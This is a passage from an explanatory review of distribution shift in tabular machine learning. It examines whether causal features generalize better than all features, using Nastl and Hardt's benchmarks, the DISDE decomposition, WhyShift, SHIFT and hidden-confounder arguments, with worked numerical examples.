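Either way, Nastl and Hardt point out that the exception doesn't favour causal predictors. It does show that using every column isn't always best. A developer with data only from the training schools would have had no obvious reason to suspect this column.

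### Robustness tests

Nastl and Hardt trained about 468,000 more models to check their findings. They used about 170,000 of these to test whether the findings would hold if they had mislabeled one feature. They removed each causal feature in turn from the causal set, and added each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. Apart from the ASSISTments exception, none of the reduced causal sets did better out-of-domain than the full set of features. Adding a feature to the arguably causal set left accuracy about the same or improved it.

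These tests allow for only one wrong label at a time, so they don't measure the effect of several at once. One might expect several wrong labels in a set of 43 arguably causal features.

In the largest check, Nastl and Hardt trained 280,000 models on random subsets of the features. For each of 14 tasks, they drew 500 subsets and trained four of the strongest kinds of model on each. They skipped the two tasks with 7,491 features, where 500 subsets would be a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. Except on ASSISTments, no subset significantly beat the full set of features.

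This is good evidence that leaving out columns at random doesn't help, but weaker evidence about sets of causes. If each of the 25 features in the diabetes task has an even chance of being in a subset, the chance that a subset contains all four causal features and none of the six anti-causal ones is 1 in 1,024. More likely than not, 500 draws will include no such subset.

Nastl and Hardt also removed non-causal and anti-causal features from the full set one at a time to see which ones were important. They had labeled several of the important ones as neither causes nor effects. For income, these included marital status, insurance through an employer, and relationship to the head of the household. For voting, they included opinions on abortion and gun control, and for sepsis, it was the hospital. Nastl and Hardt suggest that such features carry information about people's social and economic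 circumstances, an idea discussed in a later section under hidden causes.

### How strong a shift has to be

The paper also includes a simulation with a known causal structure. The simulated data contain a cause and an effect of the target, a "spurious" feature and several confounders. The relationships are either linear, with random weights between −1 and 1, or come from a randomly generated neural network. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. Nastl and Hardt trained models on 1,000 samples to predict whether the target is above zero. They then shifted one part of the system by an amount between 0 and 10 and tested the models on 1,000 new samples.

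The model with all features had the best accuracy unless the shift affected only the anti-causal feature, and even then the causal features were best only when the shift was strong. Nastl and Hardt don't give a general threshold, and their plots show example runs with randomly drawn relationships, so the threshold would vary between runs.

This agrees with the arithmetic in the previous section. But the simulation includes shifts without the changes that the proof relies on, which cut the link between an effect and the outcome. It may therefore make the case for causal features look weaker than a test with both kinds of change would.

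### Which assumptions fail in these tasks

Most obviously, the data lack some of the parents. The diabetes data omit age, although the risk of diabetes rises with age. They also omit race, because it defines the domains. Nastl and Hardt do count race as a cause of high blood pressure in the task where it is available. In the unemployment task, education defines the domains and is likewise unavailable to the model. When the variable that separates the domains also affects the outcome and the model can't use it, we should expect P(Y|X) to differ between domains.

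Because their strict rule might leave out parents, Nastl and Hardt also included the arguably causal set. But this wider set is likely to contain effects of the outcome as well, so neither set is the one the theorem is about.

They would presumably reply that anyone who wants to use causal features has to work with the same columns and the same uncertainty. That is a convincing answer to the practical question, since a developer should use all the columns if the best available list of causes performs worse. But it doesn't settle whether relationships with causes are more stable than relationships with effects. Even if they are, a weak or incomplete list of causes could perform worse than all the columns.

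The fifth assumption, enough data, also fails in some tasks. In the voting task, the respondent's state is one of the eight causal features, but the new domain is the South, and none of its states appear in the training data. In the public insurance task, three of the eight causal features record difficulty with hearing, seeing or thinking. The training data cover only people without a disability, so these features should have the same value for nearly everyone, and a model can't learn how they relate to the outcome. The all-features models have the same problem with these three features, but they can also use features that the causal models lack.

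Another objection is that the domains may not differ enough. The link between blood pressure and diabetes, for example, may be much the same in every racial group. Nastl and Hardt measured the outcome-conditional shift in each task using a distance metric from TableShift. The three smallest values were for blood lead (0.01), high blood pressure (0.04) and diabetes (0.10), while income had 1.40 and several tasks had values in the millions or billions. These values are only a rough guide because the scale is hard to compare across datasets with different columns, but they suggest that the objection is reasonable for some of the health tasks. It is weaker for public insurance, where the plotted accuracies fall from around 80% in-domain to between 40% and 70% in the new domain, and using all features was still the best choice.

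*A Shift in Perspective* makes a related criticism.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the causal features have an unstable relationship with the outcome, while many non-causal features have a stable one. On this view, it is unsurprising that models using all features predict better. The paper argues that because Nastl and Hardt didn't check stability before choosing their features, their results suggest that the assumptions of causal generalization don't hold, and don't test whether causal predictors generalize better.

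Nastl and Hardt agree about the assumptions. Whether they should have checked stability first depends on which data they would have used. A check across the training domains is fair, and half of the tasks have enough domains for it. Including the new domain would use information that a developer wouldn't have. It would also change the question, since a feature that passes the check is worth keeping whether or not it is a cause.

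The theorem is about worst-case error, but these tasks measure accuracy in only one new domain. A model could be better in New England and much worse in an untested region. Some evidence from other data suggests that the choice of criterion matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposes a training method that tries to separate causal from anti-causal information. Its average accuracy across domains was only competitive with other methods, but its accuracy in the worst domain was the best. That doesn't show that simply selecting causal features would do the same on these sixteen tasks. Testing this would require holding out each region or school in turn and comparing the lowest accuracies.

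Nastl and Hardt seem to have become more careful about how widely their result applies. In the abstract of the first version, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), they wrote that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features". They removed this advice from the later abstract and changed the title to a question. The discussion keeps the advice but limits it to the datasets they studied. They also argue that proponents of causal methods now bear the burden of proof and should provide real datasets where these methods succeed.

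### Choosing between feature sets with a few new cases

Researchers have since started to study when causal knowledge helps a developer who has some data from the new domain. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons why ordinary training often beats predictors restricted to invariant features. Developers usually can't tell from the training domains which features are invariant, and even the right set may predict poorly in the new domain.

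They illustrate the second reason with skin cancer, where a symptom that arises in the same way in both populations can be worth using as a predictor alongside the causes. The developer may not know whether the symptom has shifted, but a few labelled patients from the new population can help to decide.

The number of patients needed depends on the margin Δ between the errors of the candidate models in the new population. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear regression, with plenty of training data and a limited shift in the features, a number proportional to 1/Δ is enough, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a margin of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 patients instead of 100. They also prove that no method can reliably do better than the 1/Δ rate. Large shifts tend to produce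 large margins, so causal knowledge is easiest to exploit in the situations where, according to the theorem, it should matter.

For a task like diabetes, where the models differ by a point or less, a small sample would rarely identify the better feature set. But choosing the wrong one would make little difference, as long as the new domain is that similar.

### When the best classifier carries over

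Nastl and Hardt suggest a possible explanation for their results. If all domains are positive reweightings of one another, they write, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest errors in every other. A positive reweighting makes some kinds of people more common and others rarer, without removing any kind entirely. Since standard models often come close to the best possible classifier on tabular data, Nastl and Hardt conclude that a developer should approximate that classifier with all available features.

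The observation needs one more condition. Write the new distribution as

q(x, y) = w(x, y) · p(x, y)

where w is the weight. If w depends only on the features x, then P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, and the best prediction for each x is the same too. This is covariate shift. If w also depends on the outcome, the claim can fail. Suppose that 60% of people with certain feature values have the outcome, so the best prediction for them is "yes". Now double the number of cases without the outcome. The share with the outcome becomes

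0.6 / (0.6 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.43

and the best prediction is "no". Every weight here is positive, so positive weights aren't enough.

A weaker version survives. The best prediction for a group stays "yes" as long as

w(x, 1) / w(x, 0) > P(Y=0|x) / P(Y=1|x)

If 95% of a group have the outcome, doubling the cases without it only lowers the share to about 90%. Those cases would have to increase more than 19-fold to change the prediction. So a classifier can withstand a considerable outcome-conditional shift if the features nearly determine the outcome. This may be part of why more features help, since each informative column moves some people's probabilities away from 50% and makes their predictions harder to overturn. But the argument only covers yes-or-no predictions. A change from 95% to 90% would still mislead a doctor who uses the estimated risk itself.

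The requirement that weights depend only on features can hold for one list of features and fail for another. In the earlier example with smoking and obesity, it holds only if the model has both. If the domains in the benchmark differ mostly in this way, a model with all the columns would be more accurate than a model with only a few causes, and could also lose less accuracy.

We also can't assume positive weights. No weight can turn zero southern voters in the training data into thousands in the test data. Even when positive weights exist, a fitted model is close to the best classifier only where it had enough examples, so giving rare groups more weight can expose its errors.

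One can check whether the explanation fits a given task by comparing people with the same values on all the features. If it fits, they should have the outcome about equally often in the old and new domains. If their rates differ enough to move many of them across 50%, using all the features must help for another reason.

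## Measuring whether the features or the outcomes shift: DISDE and the WhyShift datasets

Ideally, checking whether two domains differ only in their features would mean comparing people from each domain with identical values on every feature. With twenty features, hardly anyone has an exact match in the other domain, so researchers compare weighted averages instead. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It splits a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to covariate shift (X-shift) and a part due to outcome-conditional shift (Y|X-shift).

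### How DISDE works

Let P be the training domain and Q the new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error in P on people with feature values x, and R_Q(x) the same average in Q. The model makes the same prediction for x in both domains, so if the two errors differ, P(Y|X) must differ between the domains at x.

We can't average this difference over everyone, because R_P(x) is undefined for feature values that never occur in the training domain, and R_Q(x) for values that never occur in the new one. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the errors on a third, shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to feature values that are common in both domains:

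s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The total change in error is then a sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first and last bracketed terms are X-shift, because in them the mix of people changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The middle term is Y|X-shift, because P(Y|X) changes while the mix stays fixed.

Nobody can sample from S directly, but one can estimate the terms as follows.

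1. Pool the feature rows from both domains and train a classifier to predict which domain each row came from.
2. Weight each training row by the estimated probability that it came from the new domain, and each new row by the probability that it came from the training domain. (If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
3. Compute the model's weighted average error on each set of rows. These are the estimates of E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
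4. Subtract neighbouring values in the sequence E_P[R_P], E_S[R_P], E_S[R_Q], E_Q[R_Q].

We can do this by hand for the smoking example. In State A, 20% of people are former smokers, and the diabetes rate is 20% among them and 10% among everyone else. Suppose a new State D has 60% former smokers, with diabetes rates of 24% and 14%. A model that always predicts "no diabetes" has an error of 12% in State A and 20% in State D.

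If each state contributes the same number of rows, a former smoker has a 75% chance of coming from State D, and anyone else has a one-in-three chance. After weighting, former smokers make up 36% of each sample.

| What changes | Error before | Error after | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A's mix of smokers becomes the shared mix | 12.0% | 13.6% | X-shift, 1.6 points |
| State A's diabetes rates become State D's | 13.6% | 17.6% | Y\|X-shift, 4.0 points |
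| The shared mix becomes State D's mix | 17.6% | 20.0% | X-shift, 2.4 points |

So half of the eight-point loss is Y|X-shift. If the higher rates in State D come entirely from obesity, as in the earlier example, adding an obesity column would turn that half into X-shift as well.

No other model based on smoking would do better in State D, because the risk is still below 50% in both groups. A large Y|X term may therefore mean only that the outcome has become harder to predict, even if the model learned nothing it should unlearn. The term can also be near zero when P(Y|X) has changed, because the change can raise the error for some people and lower it for others.

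### From West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues first tried the method on a shift they had constructed themselves. They used 2018 US census data to predict whether someone is employed, and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so its absence creates a Y|X-shift. A model trained in West Virginia had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE divided the loss like this:

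| Term | Estimate | Standard error, by three methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-shift, West Virginia to shared mix | 0.78 points | 0.7–1.0 |
| Y\|X-shift | 6.29 points | 1.0–1.2 |
| X-shift, shared mix to Maryland | 1.35 points | 0.7–0.9 |

The terms add up to 8.4 points, consistent with the rounded accuracies, and Y|X-shift makes up three quarters of that. The X-shift terms are small enough that they could be mostly noise. Cai and colleagues then added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginia data, and its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

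They also constructed the opposite case, in which a model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.4 points on the general population. DISDE attributed 17.2 of those points to the last X-shift term and essentially none to Y|X-shift. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, the loss was about 7.5 points, again nearly all from X-shift, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Reweighting wouldn't have helped the model trained only on people aged 25 or under, which needed data on older people. In his slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong recommends collecting new data or changing the features when the Y|X term is large.

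DISDE also works with any set of variables Z in place of X. Cai and colleagues used this to study models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They used the features the neural network had learned as Z. With ordinary training, the model lost 7.4 points, all of it due to X-shift. With DANN, a method that trains the network so that its features for images from the two periods are hard to tell apart, the model lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were Y|X-shift. The images were the same for both models, so whether the loss counted as X-shift or Y|X-shift depended entirely on the features the network learned.

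### How common Y|X-shift is

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), applied DISDE to a collection of datasets they call WhyShift. It consists of five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records, mostly split by state or city. They trained 22 kinds of model with more than 86,000 settings in all, and used the best XGBoost model for each pair of domains in the decomposition. They selected seven pairs to illustrate different patterns:

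| Outcome | Training data → new domain | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to Y\|X-shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
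| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues found so little natural X-shift that they created the last pair by sampling different age groups from the same state.

Among the pairs in the WhyShift paper where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, Y|X-shift accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of the loss in 70.2%. The paper's introduction instead describes 80% of such pairs as "primarily" due to Y|X-shift, and Namkoong repeats this figure in his slides. Neither the introduction nor the slides give a cut-off for "primarily". If it means more than half, the 80% and the 87.2% can't both be right.

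The number of pairs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues write that 169 pairs lost more than 8 points, but elsewhere they describe 169 as the number of possible pairs. The second description fits better because the six natural settings have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible new domains, which add up to 169. One of those pairs, New York in 2010 and 2017, lost only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%. The percentages would fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47, for example, so the number of pairs with large losses may be much smaller than 169.

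The pairs are not independent, because 150 of the 169 use one of three training sets: incomes in California, changes of address in Mississippi and health insurance in Nebraska. If Nebraska's insurance rules are unusual, they could produce a Y|X-shift in dozens of pairs. The study is good evidence that Y|X-shift accounts for most large losses between American states for models with these features, but much weaker evidence about hospitals or schools, which it doesn't cover.

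Liu and colleagues' November 2024 revision of the paper is titled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. Its abstract describes 60,000 configurations and still reports that Y|X-shifts are the most common in the collection, and that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

### Demographic splits

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern when the domains are demographic groups from the same dataset. They trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest, for example from white men to non-white women. They measured relative regret:

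E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1

Here f_P is the best model for the training group, and the minimum is over models of the same kind. If f_P misclassifies 22% of the new group and the best model for that group misclassifies 20%, the relative regret is 10%. The relative regret was small for all five of the common datasets they tried, including BRFSS, the health survey behind the diabetes task. They conclude that P(Y|X) largely transfers between these groups.

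This is a reasonable reading, although regret only reflects changes that alter the best yes-or-no prediction. In the smoking example, regret in State D is zero even though the diabetes rate is four points higher in both groups. But regret is arguably the more relevant measure for a comparison of accuracies like Nastl and Hardt's. If a classifier trained on one racial group is close to the best one for the others, there is little reason to remove any of its features.

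Nastl and Hardt's explanation is that the best classifier carries over because the domains are reweightings of one another. This therefore looks plausible for the diabetes task, which they split by race, but less plausible for tasks split by geography. However, their income task tests models in New England, which probably resembles the rest of the United States more than Puerto Rico does.

### English proficiency in Puerto Rico

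Liu and colleagues examined the move from California to Puerto Rico in more detail. They fitted a separate income model for each place with the shared-distribution weights, and used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college graduates working at least 35 hours a week in fields like management, finance, law and education.

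They suspected that such jobs depend on communication, and therefore on language. English is the main language in California, while most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The standard income dataset has no column for English proficiency, so they added one from the Census Bureau's survey. In the July 2023 version of the paper, accuracy falls from 81.7% to 71.4% without this column, and from 81.8% to 79.7% with it. The published version reports the same losses, 10.3 and 2.1 points, but its figure shows slightly different accuracies. The column improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 kinds of model.

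Liu and colleagues infer that P(Y|X) is roughly the same in both places once English proficiency is among the features, but incomes in Puerto Rico are a reason to doubt this.

In the full dataset, 89.4% of people in Puerto Rico earn less than $50,000, compared with 58.9% in California. Predicting a low income for every Puerto Rican would be about 89% accurate, while the improved model is 79.7% accurate. If P(Y|X) were the same in both places, a well-fitted model from California should do at least as well as that constant prediction, but the improved model makes nearly twice as many errors. Either P(Y|X) still differs, or the model is poorly fitted for kinds of people who are common in Puerto Rico and rare in California. The loss in accuracy looks small only because it is measured against accuracy in California, where incomes are harder to predict.

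The new column may also have helped for another reason. A model trained in California may learn to predict lower incomes for people with limited English. It will then predict lower incomes for much of Puerto Rico, which improves its accuracy whatever the real reason for low incomes there. One could test this by comparing Puerto Ricans who speak fluent English with fluent Californians who have the same education, job and hours. If language is the main cause of the shift, the two groups should earn about the same.

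Adding English proficiency did not help significantly in South Dakota, where accuracy was 9.9 points lower than in California and 65% of the loss was due to Y|X-shift. The loss is about as large as in Puerto Rico and mostly of the same type, but it must have a different cause. DISDE can indicate that a relevant variable may be missing, but finding out which one requires knowledge of the place.

When nobody can name the missing variable, a developer can instead collect outcomes from the new domain. Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data, chosen either at random or from the group for which the two income models gave different predictions. Choosing people from that group improved accuracy more than choosing them at random.

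### When an effect of the outcome changes

A Y|X-shift over all features can also come from a change in an effect of the outcome, as when doctors apply the high-blood-pressure label more widely. The Y|X-shifts in WhyShift therefore don't show that the theorem's second assumption, an unchanged outcome mechanism, usually fails.

The two possibilities can even look identical to DISDE. Take the earlier model with one cause and one effect, Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + n, and raise either the effect or the outcome by 2:

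| Change in the new domain | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Y\|X term over both features | Error of the causal predictor X1 | Y\|X term over X1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect rises: X2 = Y + n + 2 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 |
| Outcome rises: Y = X1 + e + 2 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1 | 1 → 5 | 4 |

The features have the same joint distribution in both rows, and the all-features predictor loses the same amount, so all three DISDE terms are equal. Only the direction of the errors differs, because on average the predictor overestimates the outcome by 1 when the effect rises and underestimates it by 1 when the outcome rises.

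The causal predictor loses no performance when the effect changes, but it loses four times as much as the all-features predictor when the outcome mechanism changes. The all-features predictor loses less because it uses X2, which rises along with Y and so reflects part of the change. An all-features model can therefore be less vulnerable than a causal one to a change in how the causes act.

The table suggests testing the theorem's assumptions more directly by running DISDE with Z set to the causal parents and a model that uses only those parents. If the model uses other features too, the middle term will include any change in those features among people with the same values for the causal parents, and in the first row that term would still be 1.

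If the Y|X term is large for the all-features model and near zero for the parents-only model, the way the outcome affects other features has probably changed. In that situation, the theorem gives causal features the advantage. If the term is large for both models, either the outcome mechanism or an unmeasured cause has changed, and removing the effects of the outcome is unlikely to help. Cai and colleagues ran the general version of DISDE on census columns and learned image features, but didn't choose either for their causal role. Nastl and Hardt's feature labels could be used to run the test on their tasks.

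We can only guess at the result for the WhyShift pairs. In the income data, the features that marked out the disputed group in Puerto Rico, such as education, occupation and working hours, look more like causes of income than effects, so a parents-only model would probably do worse under that shift too. The address data are more ambiguous. The outcome is whether someone moved in the past year, but a census form describes people's circumstances at the time of the survey, so some of the 21 features may be effects of the move.

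### Attributing losses to particular variables

Other methods try to identify which variables cause a drop in performance. Cai and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Zhang and colleagues that uses Shapley values, which assign each shift its average contribution over all the orders in which the shifts could be added. According to Liu and colleagues, this line of work relies on a known causal graph. With a correct graph, one could in principle separate a change in how diabetes leads to a blood-pressure label from a change in how smoking leads to diabetes. But anyone who had that graph would already know which features are causes, which is usually difficult to establish.

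*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces a method called SHIFT, which looks for explanations that hold in every subgroup. A model can lose little accuracy overall and still fail badly for, say, older women, and an average like the one in DISDE would hide this. SHIFT considers many candidate shifts, each involving one variable or a small set of variables. For a covariate shift in the variables X_s, the candidate distribution is

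p_s(x) = p_1(x_s) · p_0(x_−s | x_s)

Here p_0 is the source distribution, p_1 is the target distribution, and x_−s is the remaining features. The chosen variables take their target frequencies, while the remaining features keep their source relationship to them. For outcome shifts, SHIFT defines each candidate relative to the source domain's outcome probabilities, much as in model recalibration. A candidate explains the loss if the unexplained part is within a set tolerance in every subgroup.

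SHIFT's null hypothesis is that a candidate variable explains the loss, and it flags the variable as potentially important if the test fails to reject this hypothesis. With a small sample, the test will reject few of these hypotheses, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that there weren't enough data.

The variable that SHIFT flags also may not be the one whose mechanism changed. Suppose doctors in the new domain apply the high-blood-pressure label to healthier people. SHIFT's candidate for this variable would raise the number of people with the label but keep their other characteristics the same, so the people it describes would be sicker than those who actually have the label in the new domain. The candidate matches an intervention on blood-pressure labels only if nothing else in the data influences who gets one.

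### Domains that barely overlap

DISDE works only if the two domains include people with similar features. If they don't, the shared distribution doesn't exist and the decomposition is invalid, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge.

Partial overlap causes problems too. Suppose former smokers make up 1% of people in one state and 99% in another. The shared distribution is then half former smokers. In a sample of 1,000 people from the first state, the ten former smokers receive half of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on whether two or three of them have diabetes. The standard errors will be large, and the theory behind them assumes that the true probabilities the classifier estimates stay away from 0 and 1.

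DISDE also cannot detect a change in outcomes among groups missing from the training data. For the model trained on people aged 25 or under, it could compare outcomes only among the young, and it attributed the loss on older people to X-shift. That was correct, because Cai and colleagues had drawn both samples from the same population. But DISDE would still have attributed the loss to X-shift if employment had also worked differently for older people in the new domain.

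At least two of the sixteen tasks have this problem, because a domain classifier could rely on the respondent's state in the voting task and on the disability features in the public insurance task. Dropping these columns from Z could restore some overlap, but Nastl and Hardt labeled them as causes, so the middle term would no longer measure whether the outcome is stable given its known causes.

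## Hidden causes as an explanation for the advantage of all features

Adding English proficiency to the census data made a Californian income model much more accurate in Puerto Rico. Missing variables may also explain why models using all features did better in the sixteen tasks. If the data lack some causes of the outcome, other columns can partly stand in for them, even columns that don't affect the outcome.

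### A proxy for a missing cause

Let X be a measured cause of Y, U a cause that nobody measured, and W a proxy for U that has no effect on Y:

Y = X + U + e

W = U + v

If Y is income and X is education, U could be how well someone speaks English and W could be how often they read English-language newspapers. X, U, e and v are independent with variance 1. They all have mean 0 in the training data, but U has mean m in the new domain.

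The best predictor from X alone is X itself. It leaves out U and e, so its error is 2 in training and 2 + m² in the new domain. With both features, the best predictor is X + W/2, because half of the variation in W is noise. Its error is 1.5 in training and 1.5 + m²/4 in the new domain. At m = 2, the errors in the new domain are 6 and 2.5. The proxy W lowers the error in training and also makes it grow more slowly as U shifts, because W shifts with U and the predictor captures half of that shift.

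The way X and U produce Y is the same in both domains, and X is a real cause. Even so, people with the same X have a higher average Y in the new domain, by m. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give the general form. Write C for the measured causes and j for the domain:

P_j(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, U) · P_j(U | C) dU

The first factor is stable as long as the outcome mechanism is. The second, how common each value of U is among people with the same measured causes, can differ between domains. When it does, the measured causes are usually no longer an invariant set, and the theorem no longer supports using them alone. The first assumption in the earlier list, that the data include all the parents, fails here.

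Adding W doesn't fully restore invariance. The average of Y given both features is X + W/2 + m/2, so the outcome-conditional shift is half as large as before. More proxies shrink it further. With k proxies, each with its own independent noise, the error is

1 + 1/(k+1) + m²/(k+1)²

With nine of them, the error at m = 2 is only 1.14. Some of the features that mattered in Nastl and Hardt's income task could work like this. For example, having insurance through an employer may indicate a permanent job at a large firm, which the census doesn't record directly.

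Now suppose that U stays the same but the measurement of W changes, so that W = U + v + d. The error of X alone stays at 2, while that of X + W/2 becomes 1.5 + d²/4. Including the proxy therefore makes predictions worse once d exceeds 1.41, which is one standard deviation of W. With nine proxies, the causal predictor does better only if a single proxy shifts by more than 9.5, or if all nine shift together by more than 1.05. So a predictor that uses many survey questions as proxies is fairly safe if one question changes, but not if a new questionnaire shifts all the answers in the same direction.

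### What confounding adds

In this example, U affects Y but not X. Adding an arrow from U to X makes U a hidden confounder of X and Y. Let X = U + u, where u also has variance 1. The regression on X alone is then 1.5X, as in the earlier confounding example, and the best predictor from X and W together is (4X + W)/3.

| Causal structure | Change in the new domain | Error with X only | Error with X and W |
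| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U affects only Y and W | U rises by m | 2 + m² | 1.5 + m²/4 |
| U affects only Y and W | Measurement of W rises by d | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| U also affects X | U rises by m | 1.5 + m²/4 | 1.33 + m²/9 |
| U also affects X | Measurement of W rises by d | 1.5 | 1.33 + d²/9 |
| U also affects X | X rises by c for some other reason | 1.5 + c²/4 | 1.33 + c²/9 |

With confounding, W is less useful because X already contains some information about U. At m = 2, W lowers the error by 0.7 instead of 3.5, and it starts to raise the error at d = 1.22 instead of 1.41.

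The last row shows that a proxy also protects the model against changes in X itself. The regression on X alone gives X a weight of 1.5, above its true effect of 1, so it predicts too large a change when X rises for a reason other than the hidden cause. Adding W to the model lowers the weight on X to 1.33, which is closer to the true effect.

A non-causal feature can therefore help with or without confounding of X and Y, and in this example it helps more without it.

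### The argument that confounding is to blame

Reddy and colleagues nonetheless attribute the advantage of all features to hidden confounding. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B. It is zero if the two are independent. Write X for all the features, E for the domain and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

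The first term measures how informative the features are within each domain. The second measures how much the outcome's frequency differs between domains, and the third is the Y|X-shift. The last is the information in the features that the predictions don't reflect. The two middle terms can be replaced by I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y), which has the same value. Reddy and colleagues average the two versions to get a decomposition with six terms.

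They then claim a simpler result for cases where a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the outcome. The terms that measure shifts cancel, leaving

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

They conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each domain, and that relationships which hold everywhere aren't enough.

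The proof of the simpler result doesn't work. When the features are causes, it relies on both I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | X) and I(X; E | Y) ≥ I(X; E). But the differences I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X) and I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y) are always equal. The first inequality means this difference is at least zero, and the second means it is at most zero. Both can hold only if it is zero, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

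It need not be zero, as a small counterexample shows. Suppose two equally large domains have different values of U. In the first, half the people have a feature value of 1, and the outcome always equals the feature. In the second, 60% do, and the outcome is always the opposite of the feature. The prediction is the feature itself. The simpler formula gives nearly 1 bit, because the feature determines the outcome within each domain. But in the pooled data, the feature provides only about 0.0001 bits of information about the outcome.

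Learning domain-specific relationships may still be good advice, but a developer with no outcomes from the new domain has to infer from the features which relationship applies there. Reddy and colleagues simulate a case where Y rises with X within each domain, but domains with higher X have lower Y on average, so a regression on X alone gets the sign wrong. Adding each domain's summary statistics for X, such as the mean, corrects the sign, and adding a proxy for U improves the predictions further.

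In the confounded example above, the mean of X in the new domain is m, and the predictor 1.5X + m/2 has an error of 1.5 no matter how far U has shifted. This works because U affects X and nothing else moved the mean of X. If U affects only Y and W, the mean of X contains no information about the shift in U.

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem. According to Reddy and colleagues, its method trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden confounder and assumes that every confounder value in the new domain also appeared in training.

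### Eight tasks and five training methods

Reddy and colleagues also ran experiments on eight TableShift tasks, using the causal, arguably causal and full feature sets from the sixteen-task study. They compared two standard methods, XGBoost and a neural network, with three that use the domain labels. Group DRO minimizes the largest error across training domains, and VREx penalizes differences in error between domains. IRM (invariant risk minimization) searches for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first in-domain and then out-of-domain.

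| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 81.24 → 69.92 | 84.84 → 76.72 | 85.22 → 77.00 |
| Neural network | 80.51 → 69.70 | 81.93 → 73.84 | 83.64 → 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 80.92 → 69.61 | 83.76 → 73.49 | 78.40 → 72.28 |
| IRM | 67.91 → 61.21 | 68.22 → 62.96 | 71.17 → 64.89 |
| VREx | 54.39 → 56.62 | 62.32 → 63.53 | 59.74 → 63.06 |

The strictly causal set performs worst out-of-domain for every method. But for the neural network, Group DRO and VREx, the arguably causal set does better than the full set, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. These averages have no error bars and come from five random hyperparameter settings per method instead of tuned models, so such small differences may not mean much.

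The size of the gain from each added set of features is more informative. Moving from causal to arguably causal features improves XGBoost by 3.6 points in-domain and 6.8 points out-of-domain. In the worked example, W's advantage likewise grows from 0.5 to 3.5 when U shifts by 2. We would expect a larger gain in the new domain if the added features fill in for missing causes whose distribution has changed.

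The second step, from arguably causal to all features, adds the features that Reddy and colleagues' theory is about, those that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Yet it improves performance by only 0.4 points in-domain and 0.3 out-of-domain. For the neural network, performance rises 1.7 points in-domain but falls 0.5 out-of-domain, as would happen if some of the added features' relationships with the outcome had changed.

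So their data fit the idea that the strict causal set lacks important parents, but give little support to the idea that clearly non-causal proxies make up for their absence. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because the arguably causal set probably includes some proxies too.

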